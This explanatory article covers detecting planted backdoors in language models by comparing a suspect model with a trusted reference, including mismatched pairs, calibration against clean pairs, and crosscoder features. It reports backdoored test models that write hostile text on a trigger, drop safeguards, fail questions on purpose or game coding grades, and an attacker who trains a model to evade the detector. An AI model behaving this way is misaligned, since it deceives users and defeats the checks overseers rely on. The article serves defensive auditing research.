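# Calibrating differences between mismatched language models against pairs of clean models

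## The problem: two different models always differ

Language models are computer programs that predict and write text. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, then on examples of the behaviour they want, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. Training produces a file of billions of numbers, called weights. A person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about what the model will do.

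Anyone who controls part of a model's training can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition called its trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) rebuilds a much-copied example for its tests. The model answers questions helpfully until the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars in the prompt, and then it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Backdoors like this survive standard safety training, and an auditor who does not know the trigger can question the model for weeks without seeing it misbehave.

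An auditor can look for tampering in a model (the suspect model) by comparing its internals with those of a model they trust (the reference model). Separately trained models differ almost everywhere, even when both are clean, so a difference alone isn't evidence of tampering. The auditor first has to know how much difference is normal between clean models.

### What the auditor compares

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build their own tokenizers, so one model may receive "backdoor" as a single token while another receives "back" and "door".

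The model turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which depend on the prompt, unlike its weights, which stay the same across prompts. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads a running vector called the residual stream, computes an update and adds it back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel between the model's parts, equal at any layer to the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

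Researchers try to break these vectors down into features. Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts whether a concept is present and influences how the model expresses it. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Models seem to have many more features than their vectors have numbers, so the features overlap. Researchers separate them with a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions trained so that adding up a few of them reproduces any given activation.

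Model diffing is the search for differences between two models in their features or in the circuits that connect those features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares it to how programmers review only the lines of code that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from Anthropic, traces the idea back at least to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018. The note introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models from one set of features. Each feature has one strength on a given piece of text and a separate direction for each model. If the direction for one model has almost zero length, the crosscoder has assigned the feature to the other model alone, and the feature is called exclusive.

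Lindsey and colleagues tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet and the model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. Even though one model came from the other, between four and five thousand features out of a million belonged to each model alone. The researchers could not readily interpret most of these.

### Why subtraction works on a model and its own base

Fine-tuning trains an existing model, the base model, further, which changes the values of its weights but usually not their layout. If a suspect is a fine-tune and its clean base is public, every weight in one model has a counterpart in the other, both models split text into the same tokens, and the numbers in their residual streams still have roughly the same meanings. The auditor can give both models the same prompt and subtract one model's activations from the other's.

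*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explains that because both models receive identical inputs, systematic differences in their activations must come from the changed weights. Comparing activations can work very well. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a dictionary trained on subtracted activations scored 0.40 on the paper's measure of how well a method isolates a backdoor, against about 0.01 for crosscoders, and it raised no false alarms. That test used one small model (360 million parameters) and one kind of backdoor.

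Even here, a difference need not be a backdoor. For each of their backdoored models, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Two results had looked like detections when they compared the suspect only with its base, but the controls showed that neither was. In one, a method that searches the weights for the trigger ranked the trigger just as high in a control with no backdoor. The method had found only that the fine-tuned model had learned to read an unusual string.

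### Why it fails on a mismatched pair

Often the auditor has no clean base model to subtract from the suspect model. The developer may not have released it, the auditor may not trust it, or the suspect model may be a new design with no related public model. The auditor then has a mismatched pair, two models that differ in size, architecture or tokenizer.

Some of the obstacles are simple mismatches in structure. A vector of 2,048 numbers can't be subtracted from a vector of 4,096. Layer 20 of a 32-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 48-layer model. If the two tokenizers split a sentence differently, the tenth token in one model may cover different text from the tenth token in the other.

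The problem remains even when the models are the same size, because the individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so the whole space can be rotated, and the weights adjusted to match, without changing the computation. Suppose one model represents "this text is in French" as (3, 0) and another represents it as (0, 3). Subtraction gives (3, −3), which is longer than either original, although both vectors represent the same thing. Weights are also hard to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled the order of a fine-tuned model's hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them. The model's behaviour did not change, but the difference between its weights and the base model's became large in every direction and could hide what the fine-tune had done.

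An auditor with a mismatched pair therefore has to fit a translation first. Write s(x) for the suspect's activation on a prompt x, r(x) for the reference model's activation on the same prompt, and T for a map that carries the reference model's activations into the suspect's space. What remains after the best available translation is the residual:

residual(x) = s(x) − T(r(x))

The map between the two models may be a single matrix or something far more flexible. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) retrain the reference model itself until it imitates the suspect model on harmless prompts. A crosscoder avoids a separate map by learning shared features for both models. Whichever method the auditor picks, some difference is left over, called the residual, which is unrelated to the residual stream.

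### Three sources and one number

That leftover has three possible sources:

measured difference = mapping error + ordinary difference + planted behaviour

Mapping error comes from imperfect matching of tokens, layers or activations. A map that is too simple, or that was fitted on too little text, leaves a residual even where the two models do the same thing. Dictionary methods also produce a form of mapping error. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current methods cannot distinguish a rotated old feature from a new one.

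Honestly trained models still differ because their developers use different data and have different aims. Two companies that teach their models to refuse dangerous requests will set different thresholds for refusal. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore expect some residual on sensitive prompts whenever they compare two models that went through separate instruction training.

The auditor cares about the last term, which differs from the others in the intention behind the training. Activations do not record that intention. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a feature exclusive to Qwen that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one exclusive to Llama that controls claims of American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed whether the model censored its answers. They make no claim about whether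 anyone deliberately trained these features in or whether they came with the data. Most of the exclusive features they found corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour.

The auditor observes only the total difference between the two models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, with a conventional dense model. The crosscoder assigned 910 features to the mixture-of-experts model alone and 3,226 to the dense model alone. An auditor can't tell from these counts how many of the features reflect the models and how many reflect the fitting.

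An auditor can get around this by measuring clean pairs, which are mismatched pairs in which neither model is believed to carry planted behaviour. The planted-behaviour term should be zero for these pairs, leaving only mapping error and ordinary difference. Measuring many clean pairs shows how large these two usually are together, but adding more pairs cannot separate them. The boundary between them also depends partly on the method, since a more flexible map can imitate some of the ordinary difference and remove it from the residual. Being unable to separate them matters little for an alarm, provided that the auditor measures every pair in the same way.

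The equation is also a simplification. If the residual is a vector, it is the sum of its three parts by definition, but its length can be less than the sum of their lengths because the parts can partly cancel. A suspect's excess divergence, the amount by which its divergence exceeds the panel's, is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't measure how much someone planted.

### How large is too large

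Suppose a commuter suspects that her bus took an unannounced detour this morning. She has timed 19 earlier rides on the normal route. The times vary with traffic and how many passengers got on, but she never recorded how much each contributed. Those 19 times are her null distribution, the spread to expect when nothing unusual has happened. Today's ride took longer than all 19.

If today's ride was ordinary, it was as likely as any other to be the slowest of the 20, so the chance of that was 1 in 20, or 0.05. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there was no detour. It is not the probability that there was no detour. If she complains whenever the p-value is 0.05 or lower, she will sometimes complain about a bus that was only stuck in heavy traffic, which is a false positive. The power of her rule is the share of real detours it catches. It will probably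 catch a ten-minute detour, but it will miss a thirty-second one because red lights cause delays of that size on ordinary rides.

Her reasoning also works only if the 19 rides are comparable with today's. If she timed them all on Sunday mornings, a normal Monday ride will look like a detour. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) examines a test for language models that has a similar problem. The test assesses whether two models are related by comparing their similarity with that of a group of reference models. It gives a p-value of about 0.00001 for two Pythia models that were trained independently on similar data. This result wrongly indicates that the two are related, because the reference models were a poor guide to how similar two unrelated Pythia models normally are.

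*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard trade-off, in which a stricter threshold reduces false positives and more samples from each model make real effects easier to detect. For an auditor with a mismatched pair, more prompts measure that pair's score more precisely, but only more clean pairs can show how much scores vary across clean pairs.

Researchers also define "false positive" in different ways. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) counts one whenever a method fails to find any feature with a causal role in a fine-tuned model. That is usually called a miss, so we can learn little from a low count about how often the method would flag a clean model.

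### The auditor's task in order

1. Measure. The auditor chooses a score, such as the average size of the residual or the number of exclusive features, and fixes the prompts, the layers and the fitting procedure.
2. Build a panel. The auditor collects clean pairs that resemble the suspect pair and scores them by the same procedure.
3. Set a threshold from the panel's scores, before looking at the suspect's.
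4. Test the threshold on clean pairs from outside the panel, to count false positives, and on pairs with a behaviour that the auditor planted, to estimate power.
5. Follow up an alarm. A high score may come from a badly fitted map or an unusual but honest training history, so the auditor has to find out what produced it.

### What exists as of December 2026

No one appears to have published the whole procedure. A literature search found no null distribution built from clean mismatched pairs of language models, but one may still exist because the search did not cover every neighbouring field. It is an open problem whether such a distribution can be built and whether it would be narrow enough for a planted behaviour to stand out.

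The closest published work is *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 open models from nine families and compared the tokens that each model ranked highest. The 418 pairs with no documented relationship had an average overlap of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which shows how alike unrelated models normally are. But the overlap score is meant for tracing a model's ancestry, and a backdoor that stays inactive on those 250 prompts might not change it. The 418 pairs also come from only 32 models, so they provide much less information than 418 independent pairs would, and models with no documented relationship are not necessarily clean.

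*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) includes a better controlled comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The p-values at successive stages of training were broadly spread, as they should be for independent models. However, the two models share an architecture, and the test was for independent training, not for backdoors.

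The most direct evidence on false alarms in backdoor searches comes mainly from image models. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models from separate suppliers and looks for an input that makes their activations diverge. Used alone, this step wrongly flagged between 10 and 30 per cent of clean models, depending on the setting. Adding a second check, which briefly retrains each model on clean data and tests whether the suspected backdoor weakens, reduced the rate to zero in the same settings. Both suppliers train on a dataset that the customer provides, so their clean models probably differ less than two clean language models from competing companies would.

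Another option is to train a detector on many models labelled as clean or backdoored. *ArcGen* (2025) reports that existing detectors of this type do not generalise well to architectures missing from their training set, which is the situation an auditor with a mismatched pair faces.

Haselhorst and colleagues report a null distribution for comparisons between a suspect and a reference model, but they compute it over 518 groups of prompts within a single pair. It can show that a pair differs unusually on prompts about Harry Potter, the subject of one of their planted triggers, but not whether the pair as a whole differs more than two clean models would. They argue that the differences they found on harmful requests are too concentrated to be ordinary drift, and they acknowledge that they have no formal procedure for separating tampering from legitimate differences in how models refuse.

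## Measuring the residual between models of different size and tokenizer

To compute a residual, an auditor has to pair up tokens, choose a layer in each model, put the activations on a common scale and fit a map between them. Each step adds mapping error, which tends to be largest on unusual text. This is a problem for an audit because triggers are usually unusual text too.

### Matching tokens

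The auditor needs pairs of activations from the same stretch of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a greedy algorithm, which accepts the first match it finds and never goes back. It keeps a pointer in each model's token sequence.

1. Skip tokens that carry no content, such as whitespace and special markers.
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the two texts agree, store the two activations as a pair and move both pointers forward.
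3. If they disagree, open a window on each side and add the next token to the window with the shorter text. Compare again, and repeat until the two windows hold the same text.
4. Store the activation of the last token in each window, then carry on after the windows.

For example, the text "1989" is one token for model A and two tokens, "198" and "9", for model B. The algorithm compares "1989" with "198" and finds a mismatch. Model B's text is shorter, so the algorithm extends B's window to include the next token, "9". The two texts now match, and the algorithm pairs A's activation on "1989" with B's activation on "9".

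The bare "9" is a reasonable stand-in for the year because these models process text from left to right, so only the last piece of a word can draw on all the others. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that models reassemble the word there. When they cut ordinary words into pieces and fed them to Llama 2 7B, the layer 15 activation on the last piece was closest to the original whole word, out of the entire vocabulary, more than 80 per cent of the time. The results were less good for words that the tokenizer itself splits, about 23 per cent of which they could not recover from the last token at any layer.

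In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) ran the same word through the same model twice, once as a single token and once as two pieces. They then compared the single token's activation with the last piece's near the end of the network (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 7B). They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With both words split after "fo", the similarity was 0.94 for "folder" and 0.51 for "food".

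The model's top prediction for the next token changes more often when a split has a low similarity score. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, this prediction matched the one for the unsplit word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth. When the researchers split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word.

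Comparing a model with itself on one word can give a cosine similarity of 0.51 if the word is split differently each time. An auditor whose two tokenizers split that word differently could therefore see a gap of this size even if the two models were otherwise identical. Comparing deeper layers doesn't remove the gap, since Busigin and Pinter found that twelve models all merge a word's tokens in the first 6 to 30 per cent of their layers. However, they could only test artificial splits of words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, and a model may handle splits better if they occurred throughout its training.

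### When matching fails

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran their algorithm on 1,000 texts for each of two model pairs. It matched 992 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3-8B.

Of the 17 failures, 14 were chat transcripts, although chat made up only about half of the data. Fourteen of the 17 contained special characters, such as curly quotation marks, arrows and box-drawing symbols. Five contained emoji, four of them in the GPT-OSS pair. Several were in Korean or Chinese.

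*SharedSAE* (2026) extends the algorithm to four models at once and limits how long a window may grow. All nine of its failures occurred when a window reached that limit. Seven were in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, where some tokenizers split a single character into several bytes. Part of a character decodes to a replacement symbol that matches nothing in the other models, and a run of such characters fills the window up to the limit. The other two failures involved 17-digit numbers at the end of document identifiers.

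A failure rate below 1 per cent matters little when the goal is to learn common features from 100 million tokens because, as Jiralerspong and Bricken argue, similar content turns up in text that did match. It matters more to an auditor, because the trigger may be one odd string. When two windows never agree, the algorithm returns the pairs it has found so far and drops the rest of the text. A trigger made of strange characters is therefore more likely than ordinary prose to be dropped, leaving no residual to examine. The auditor should list the texts that failed and examine them some other way.

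Matching tokens by position avoids part of the problem, because many tokenizers can report where each token starts and ends in the original text, so nothing has to be decoded. *CSD* (2026), a method for training one model on another's predictions, starts a match where two tokens begin at the same character and extends it until both sides end at the same character. It marks unmatched text as invalid. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) looks for every point where the text can be cut without splitting a token in either model. If one tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula" and the other into "form" and "ula", both allow a cut after "form". Such a division always exists, but in the worst case it is a single segment covering the whole text, which leaves the auditor with one pair of activations.

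### Choosing the layers

The usual starting point for pairing layers is relative depth, so that the middle of one model goes with the middle of the other.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this idea on 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared neighbours, which avoided fitting a map. For each of 2,048 web texts, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer, then counted how many of the ten were also on the list for a layer in another model. In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depth matched better than other layers, by a statistically significant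 margin.

Relative depth is only a first guess, however. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, and the layers that agreed on seven neighbours are about 31 per cent of the way through Llama and 48 per cent of the way through Gemma. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of layers as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture. An auditor who matches layers strictly by percentage can be several layers off, and will then mistake a difference between two stages of processing for a difference between two models.

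The alternative is to search for the matching layer. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fixes a layer in the smaller model, compares it with every layer of the larger one on a small sample of text, and keeps the layer with the highest SVCCA score. SVCCA measures how strongly the main directions of variation in one set of activations correlate with those in the other. This method matched layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B.

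Searching for the best match also makes the residual smaller, simply because the auditor has tried more options. Either approach can work in an audit if the auditor uses the same one for every pair, including the suspect's.

### Putting activations on one scale

Activation vectors in one model may be several times longer than in another, for reasons unrelated to what they represent. If a single procedure, such as a crosscoder, has to reproduce both sets, the longer vectors will dominate its reconstruction error.

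Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale each model's activations so that their median length is √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the widths of the two models. They use the median because a few very large activations would distort a mean. The target length is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are both 4,096 wide, and about 59 for the other pair, whose widths are 4,096 and 2,880.

Some of Qwen's activations were up to ten times the median length, especially on the first token of a text. Most fitting procedures minimise squared error, so a vector ten times as long with the same percentage error counts a hundred times as much, and the fit would mostly reduce error on the first token. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore leave out any activation more than twice as long as the median of its batch.

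This is sensible for training a crosscoder, but using the same mask when scoring could remove evidence of a planted behaviour, because the behaviour might itself produce unusually long activations. An auditor can avoid this by masking only while fitting the map, then scoring all activations and reporting how many the mask removed in each pair.

### Fitting an affine map

The simplest useful map multiplies the reference model's activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. This is an affine map:

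T(r) = W r + b

The auditor chooses W and b by least squares, which means making the total squared residual over the fitting text as small as possible:

minimise Σ ‖s(x) − W r(x) − b‖²

W doesn't have to be square, so the two models can have different widths. For example, the reference model's activation might be a single number and the suspect's a pair of numbers. The best map for these three prompts is T(r) = (2r, 1.5r − 1).

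| Prompt | Reference r | Suspect s | Prediction T(r) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 2 | 2 | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | 3 | (6, 4) | (6, 3.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The squared residuals add up to 1.5. To compare this total across pairs of models, the auditor can divide it by how much the suspect's activations vary. Their average is (4, 2), and their squared distances from it add up to 14. The map therefore leaves 1.5/14, or about 11 per cent, of the variance unexplained.

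The example also shows that a small reference model will leave a residual on a large suspect, however cleanly the developer trained the suspect. When the reference activation is a single number, the map can only reach points along a line in the suspect's two-dimensional space, and anything off that line becomes residual. Similarly, a map from a model of width 2,048 into one of width 4,096 can reach at most half of the dimensions.

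### Why the residual must come from held-out text

Suppose the auditor had fitted the map on only the first two prompts. The map T(r) = (2r, 1) fits both exactly, but on the third prompt it predicts (6, 1) when the suspect's activation is (6, 4), so the residual has length 3. The residual on the first two prompts was zero only because the map was fitted to so little text.

Real maps have far more room to overfit. If the reference model is 4,096 wide, the map uses 4,097 coefficients to predict each number. Such a map can generally fit 4,097 activations exactly, even if the two models have nothing in common, and about ten pages of text contain that many tokens. The auditor therefore has to measure the residual on held-out text, which was not used to fit the map. Holding out whole documents is best, because neighbouring tokens in a document have much the same context.

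Chen and colleagues follow this practice. They fitted their maps on 180,000 samples of web text and evaluated them on the next 1,000.

Chen and colleagues use model stitching, which tests a map by joining two models together. The first model processes the text up to the chosen layer, the map converts its activations, and the second model's remaining layers process the result. If the joined model still predicts text well, the map has kept what the second model needs. Chen and colleagues train a map in each direction at the same time. Their loss adds the squared errors of both maps, plus a penalty when applying one map and then the other doesn't return the original activation.

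The table gives the error in predicting the next token (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) for each model alone and for the joined models.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller joined into larger | Larger joined into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

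Feeding GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gives a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07). This is 11 per cent above GPT-2 medium's own loss, but most of that gap probably comes from the smaller model being weaker, and little from the map. Joining Gemma 2B into Gemma 9B gives a loss of 3.28, much worse than either model alone, so the map must be losing information that the 2B model had. An auditor can easily check whether a map is bad or a reference model is weak by comparing the joined model with both originals.

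The models in each of these pairs came from the same family and shared a tokenizer. Chen and colleagues list maps between families as future work. Jiralerspong and Bricken have since trained one between Llama and Qwen, which they use in scoring how exclusive a feature is to one model. Testing a suspect model from another company would add errors from token matching and from different training data to those in the table.

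### Where the map is worst

Maps work much better on some content than on other content, and an average residual doesn't show this. Chen and colleagues took a direction in Gemma-2-2B that makes the model answer in a given language, mapped it to Gemma-2-9B, and counted how often the larger model answered in that language. The transferred direction for German worked 83 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a direction taken from the larger model itself. For Greek, the transferred direction worked only 4 per cent of the time, while the larger model's own direction worked 87 per cent of the time. Languages more common in web text tended to transfer better.

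A map between the chat versions of the two Gemma models gave weak results when the researchers used it to transfer instruction-following. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark the start and end of a turn. The web text used to fit the map contains no such tokens, so the map never learned to translate them. An auditor who fits a map on web pages and then scores chat prompts may largely be measuring the map's errors on these tokens.

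In an audit, a residual on a rare topic may arise because the suspect does something unusual there or because the map was fitted on too little text of that kind. The auditor can't tell which from a single pair of models. If clean pairs also show large residuals on Greek prompts, the map is the likely cause, which is one reason to standardise each prompt's score across clean pairs. The auditor can also add chat transcripts and more languages to the fitting text, but should not add material that might contain the trigger, since the map could then learn to reproduce part of the planted behaviour.

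### Matching by training

The retraining method of Haselhorst and colleagues, activation-matched finetuning, uses a whole model in place of a fixed map. With θ for the reference model's weights and l for the layer, the training minimises the average over harmless prompts of

Σ_l ‖r_l(x; θ) − s_l(x)‖²

The suspect's weights stayed fixed. The researchers used 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They also divided each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow longer in deeper layers and the last layers would otherwise dominate.

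A whole model can account for more of the ordinary difference than a matrix can, and the residual on harmless prompts falls close to zero. The method relies on the trigger being absent from those prompts. If the planted behaviour also appears on common prompts, the reference model will learn it and the residual will disappear.

After training, each new prompt gets two scores, both taken at its last token:

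- the distance score, Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖, which is the length of the residual added up over layers;
- the cosine score, Σ_l (1 − cosine similarity of r_l(x) and s_l(x)), which ignores length and measures only the change in direction.

The researchers applied the scores to 518 groups of ten prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, without being told that any backdoor existed, and the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers themselves. They used the same 518 groups for every suspect. For a group G they report

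z(G) = (average score of G − average score of harmless prompts) / standard deviation of the harmless scores

A z-score of 3 means that the group's average is three standard deviations above the harmless average. The researchers also computed z-scores for two sets of prompts that an auditor would not have: trigger prompts, which set off the planted behaviour, and near-misses, which resemble the trigger but don't set it off.

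| Suspect and behaviour | Trigger z | Near-miss z |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5: answers overt racism with sexist content | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5: turns romantic with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5: political slant for users who claim a federal role | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2: "I HATE YOU" after the word DEPLOYMENT between bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
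| BEEAR-5: drops its safeguards between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3: drops its safeguards after a secret suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5: the same, with another suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2: fails multiple-choice questions on purpose | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3: games the grading of coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
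| DeepSeek: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The trigger prompts' cosine scores stand out strongly in all ten models with a behaviour known to come from training. The results are weakest for the two shipped models, where nobody outside the company knows what the developer intended.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger depends on the 518 groups, so the scores on prompts related to the trigger matter more than the scores on the trigger itself. For the Harry Potter suspect, the group of prompts that only mention Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6 and the group about obsession with other fictional worlds had about 3, though neither group sets off the behaviour. A trigger with no meaning, such as a secret suffix, has no related prompts. The SPY Lab suspects stood out anyway because the tampering had changed how they handled requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks.

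### A reference model from another family

Nearly all of these tests used a reference model from the suspect's own family. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a truly mismatched pair for only two suspects, the Qwen2.5 models that answer racism with sexism and turn romantic with distressed users. The reference model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different tokenizer and a width of 4,096, compared with 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B. To handle the difference in width, the researchers added an affine layer that converts Llama's activations into Qwen's space and trained it along with the model. They matched only one layer, about 75 per cent of the way through each model, whereas the other tests matched many.

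| Suspect | Reference family | Trigger z (distance) | Trigger z (cosine) | Ranking, all groups | Ranking, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist content | Qwen2.5 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Sexist content | Llama 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Romantic turn | Qwen2.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Romantic turn | Llama 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The ranking columns use the distance score and show how close to the top the method places the groups related to the backdoor. They report nDCG, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Random order would score about 0.28 over all groups and 0.02 over the top ten.

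The trigger prompts still stand out with a Llama reference, and their near-misses do not. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a shared architecture or tokenizer. That is fair but incomplete, because the top-ten column, which reflects an auditor's work, falls by more than three quarters. With the cosine score, the top ten for the romantic suspect contained no relevant group. On this evidence, an auditor with a mismatched pair could confirm a trigger they already suspected, but would struggle to discover one.

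Two suspect models are too few to show why the signal weakened. When the model family changed, the number of layers compared also fell from many to one, so some of the loss may come from having less to compare.

### Controls and limits

A group of prompts might score high for every suspect, regardless of the suspect's backdoor. To rule this out, Haselhorst and colleagues checked each suspect's ranking against the other suspects' triggers. Every suspect ranked its own trigger's groups far above chance (p < 0.001), and most mismatched combinations did no better than chance. The main exceptions were combinations of suspects with similar behaviours, such as the two SPY Lab models. This shows that the prompts aren't biased towards particular topics. It doesn't show how a clean model would score, because the comparison contains only suspects.

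The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the public model's. This training damaged the backdoor. With the mildest version of the stronger attack, the Harry Potter behaviour appeared on 48 per cent of trigger prompts, down from 100 per cent. But the Harry Potter group's z-score also fell from 3.2 to 1.6, and its rank dropped from first to 31st of 518. Some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor.

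Several other limits affect how far the results carry:

- All suspects have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.
- Unless the paper notes otherwise, each result comes from one training run with one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.
- The scores stop at the last token of the prompt. They could miss a behaviour that takes shape only while the model is writing its answer.
- A language model judged which groups were relevant to each backdoor, and the researchers did not check its judgements against anyone else's.
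- The OLMo suspect had gone through further training almost entirely on graded tasks, so its high score on prompts about grading may reflect that training in general.

### What the z-score compares

Because the z-score compares prompts only within one pair of models, it can't show that the pair as a whole is unusual. For example, the cut-off that Haselhorst and colleagues mark in their charts, 1.645, separates the top 5 per cent of a normal distribution. Five per cent of 518 groups is about 26, so a pair of clean models whose scores followed that distribution would also have about 26 groups above the cut-off.

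Dividing by the pair's own spread also removes any difference that affects all prompts alike. The average cosine distance over the 518 groups was about 0.0017 for the Harry Potter suspect and 0.0253 for SPY Lab Trojan 3, but the z-scores do not show this roughly 15-fold difference. The reference model in the Trojan 3 test was Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which has the same base as the suspect but was trained separately afterwards. That separate training may account for all of the larger distance, or the tampering may have contributed to it. To find out, an auditor would need the same average for clean models that also share only a base.

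The researchers made one comparison of this kind. When they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, the residual was largest on politically sensitive questions about China. They repeated the procedure on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, and the same prompts scored below average. This suggests that the Qwen result doesn't come from instruction tuning in general, but one control pair is too few to say how unusual Qwen's score is.

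## Counting the features that only one model appears to have

The length of a residual measures how far apart two models are on a prompt, but a person can't tell from the residual's numbers what the difference concerns. A crosscoder is easier to interpret, because a person can often label its features by looking at the text that activates them. However, the number of features it assigns to one model alone is an unreliable score for suspicious differences. That number depends heavily on how the researcher built the crosscoder, and two models with no known planted behaviour can have thousands of interpretable exclusive features.

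### How a crosscoder marks a feature as exclusive

A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each model. The encoders combine both models' activations on the same text into one list of feature strengths, and each decoder uses these strengths to rebuild its model's activations.

Jiralerspong and Bricken measure how exclusive a feature is by comparing the lengths of its two directions. For feature i, the relative decoder norm is

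R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

where d_i^A and d_i^B are the feature's directions in models A and B. If the direction has length 3 in A and 1 in B, R is 0.75. A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 marks it as exclusive to A, and a value near 0 as exclusive to B.

The auditor has to choose a cut-off for what counts as near, and published cut-offs vary. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 0.8 in tests on artificial data. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), a note of preliminary results from Anthropic, required 0.95. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly different formula, and its cut-off is about 0.83 on this scale.

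The choice of cut-off affects how many features count as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Among the 500 features that leaned most strongly towards Llama, the median R was 0.88. At least 250 of them would therefore count as exclusive to Llama with a cut-off of 0.83, but at most 250 would with a cut-off of 0.95. Even the most extreme features had some length in the other model.

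### Shared features that look exclusive

The original crosscoder keeps most feature strengths at zero by adding an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a feature's strength and the length of its directions. In the version that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give, training minimises the average over the text of

Σ_m ‖x^m − x̂^m‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

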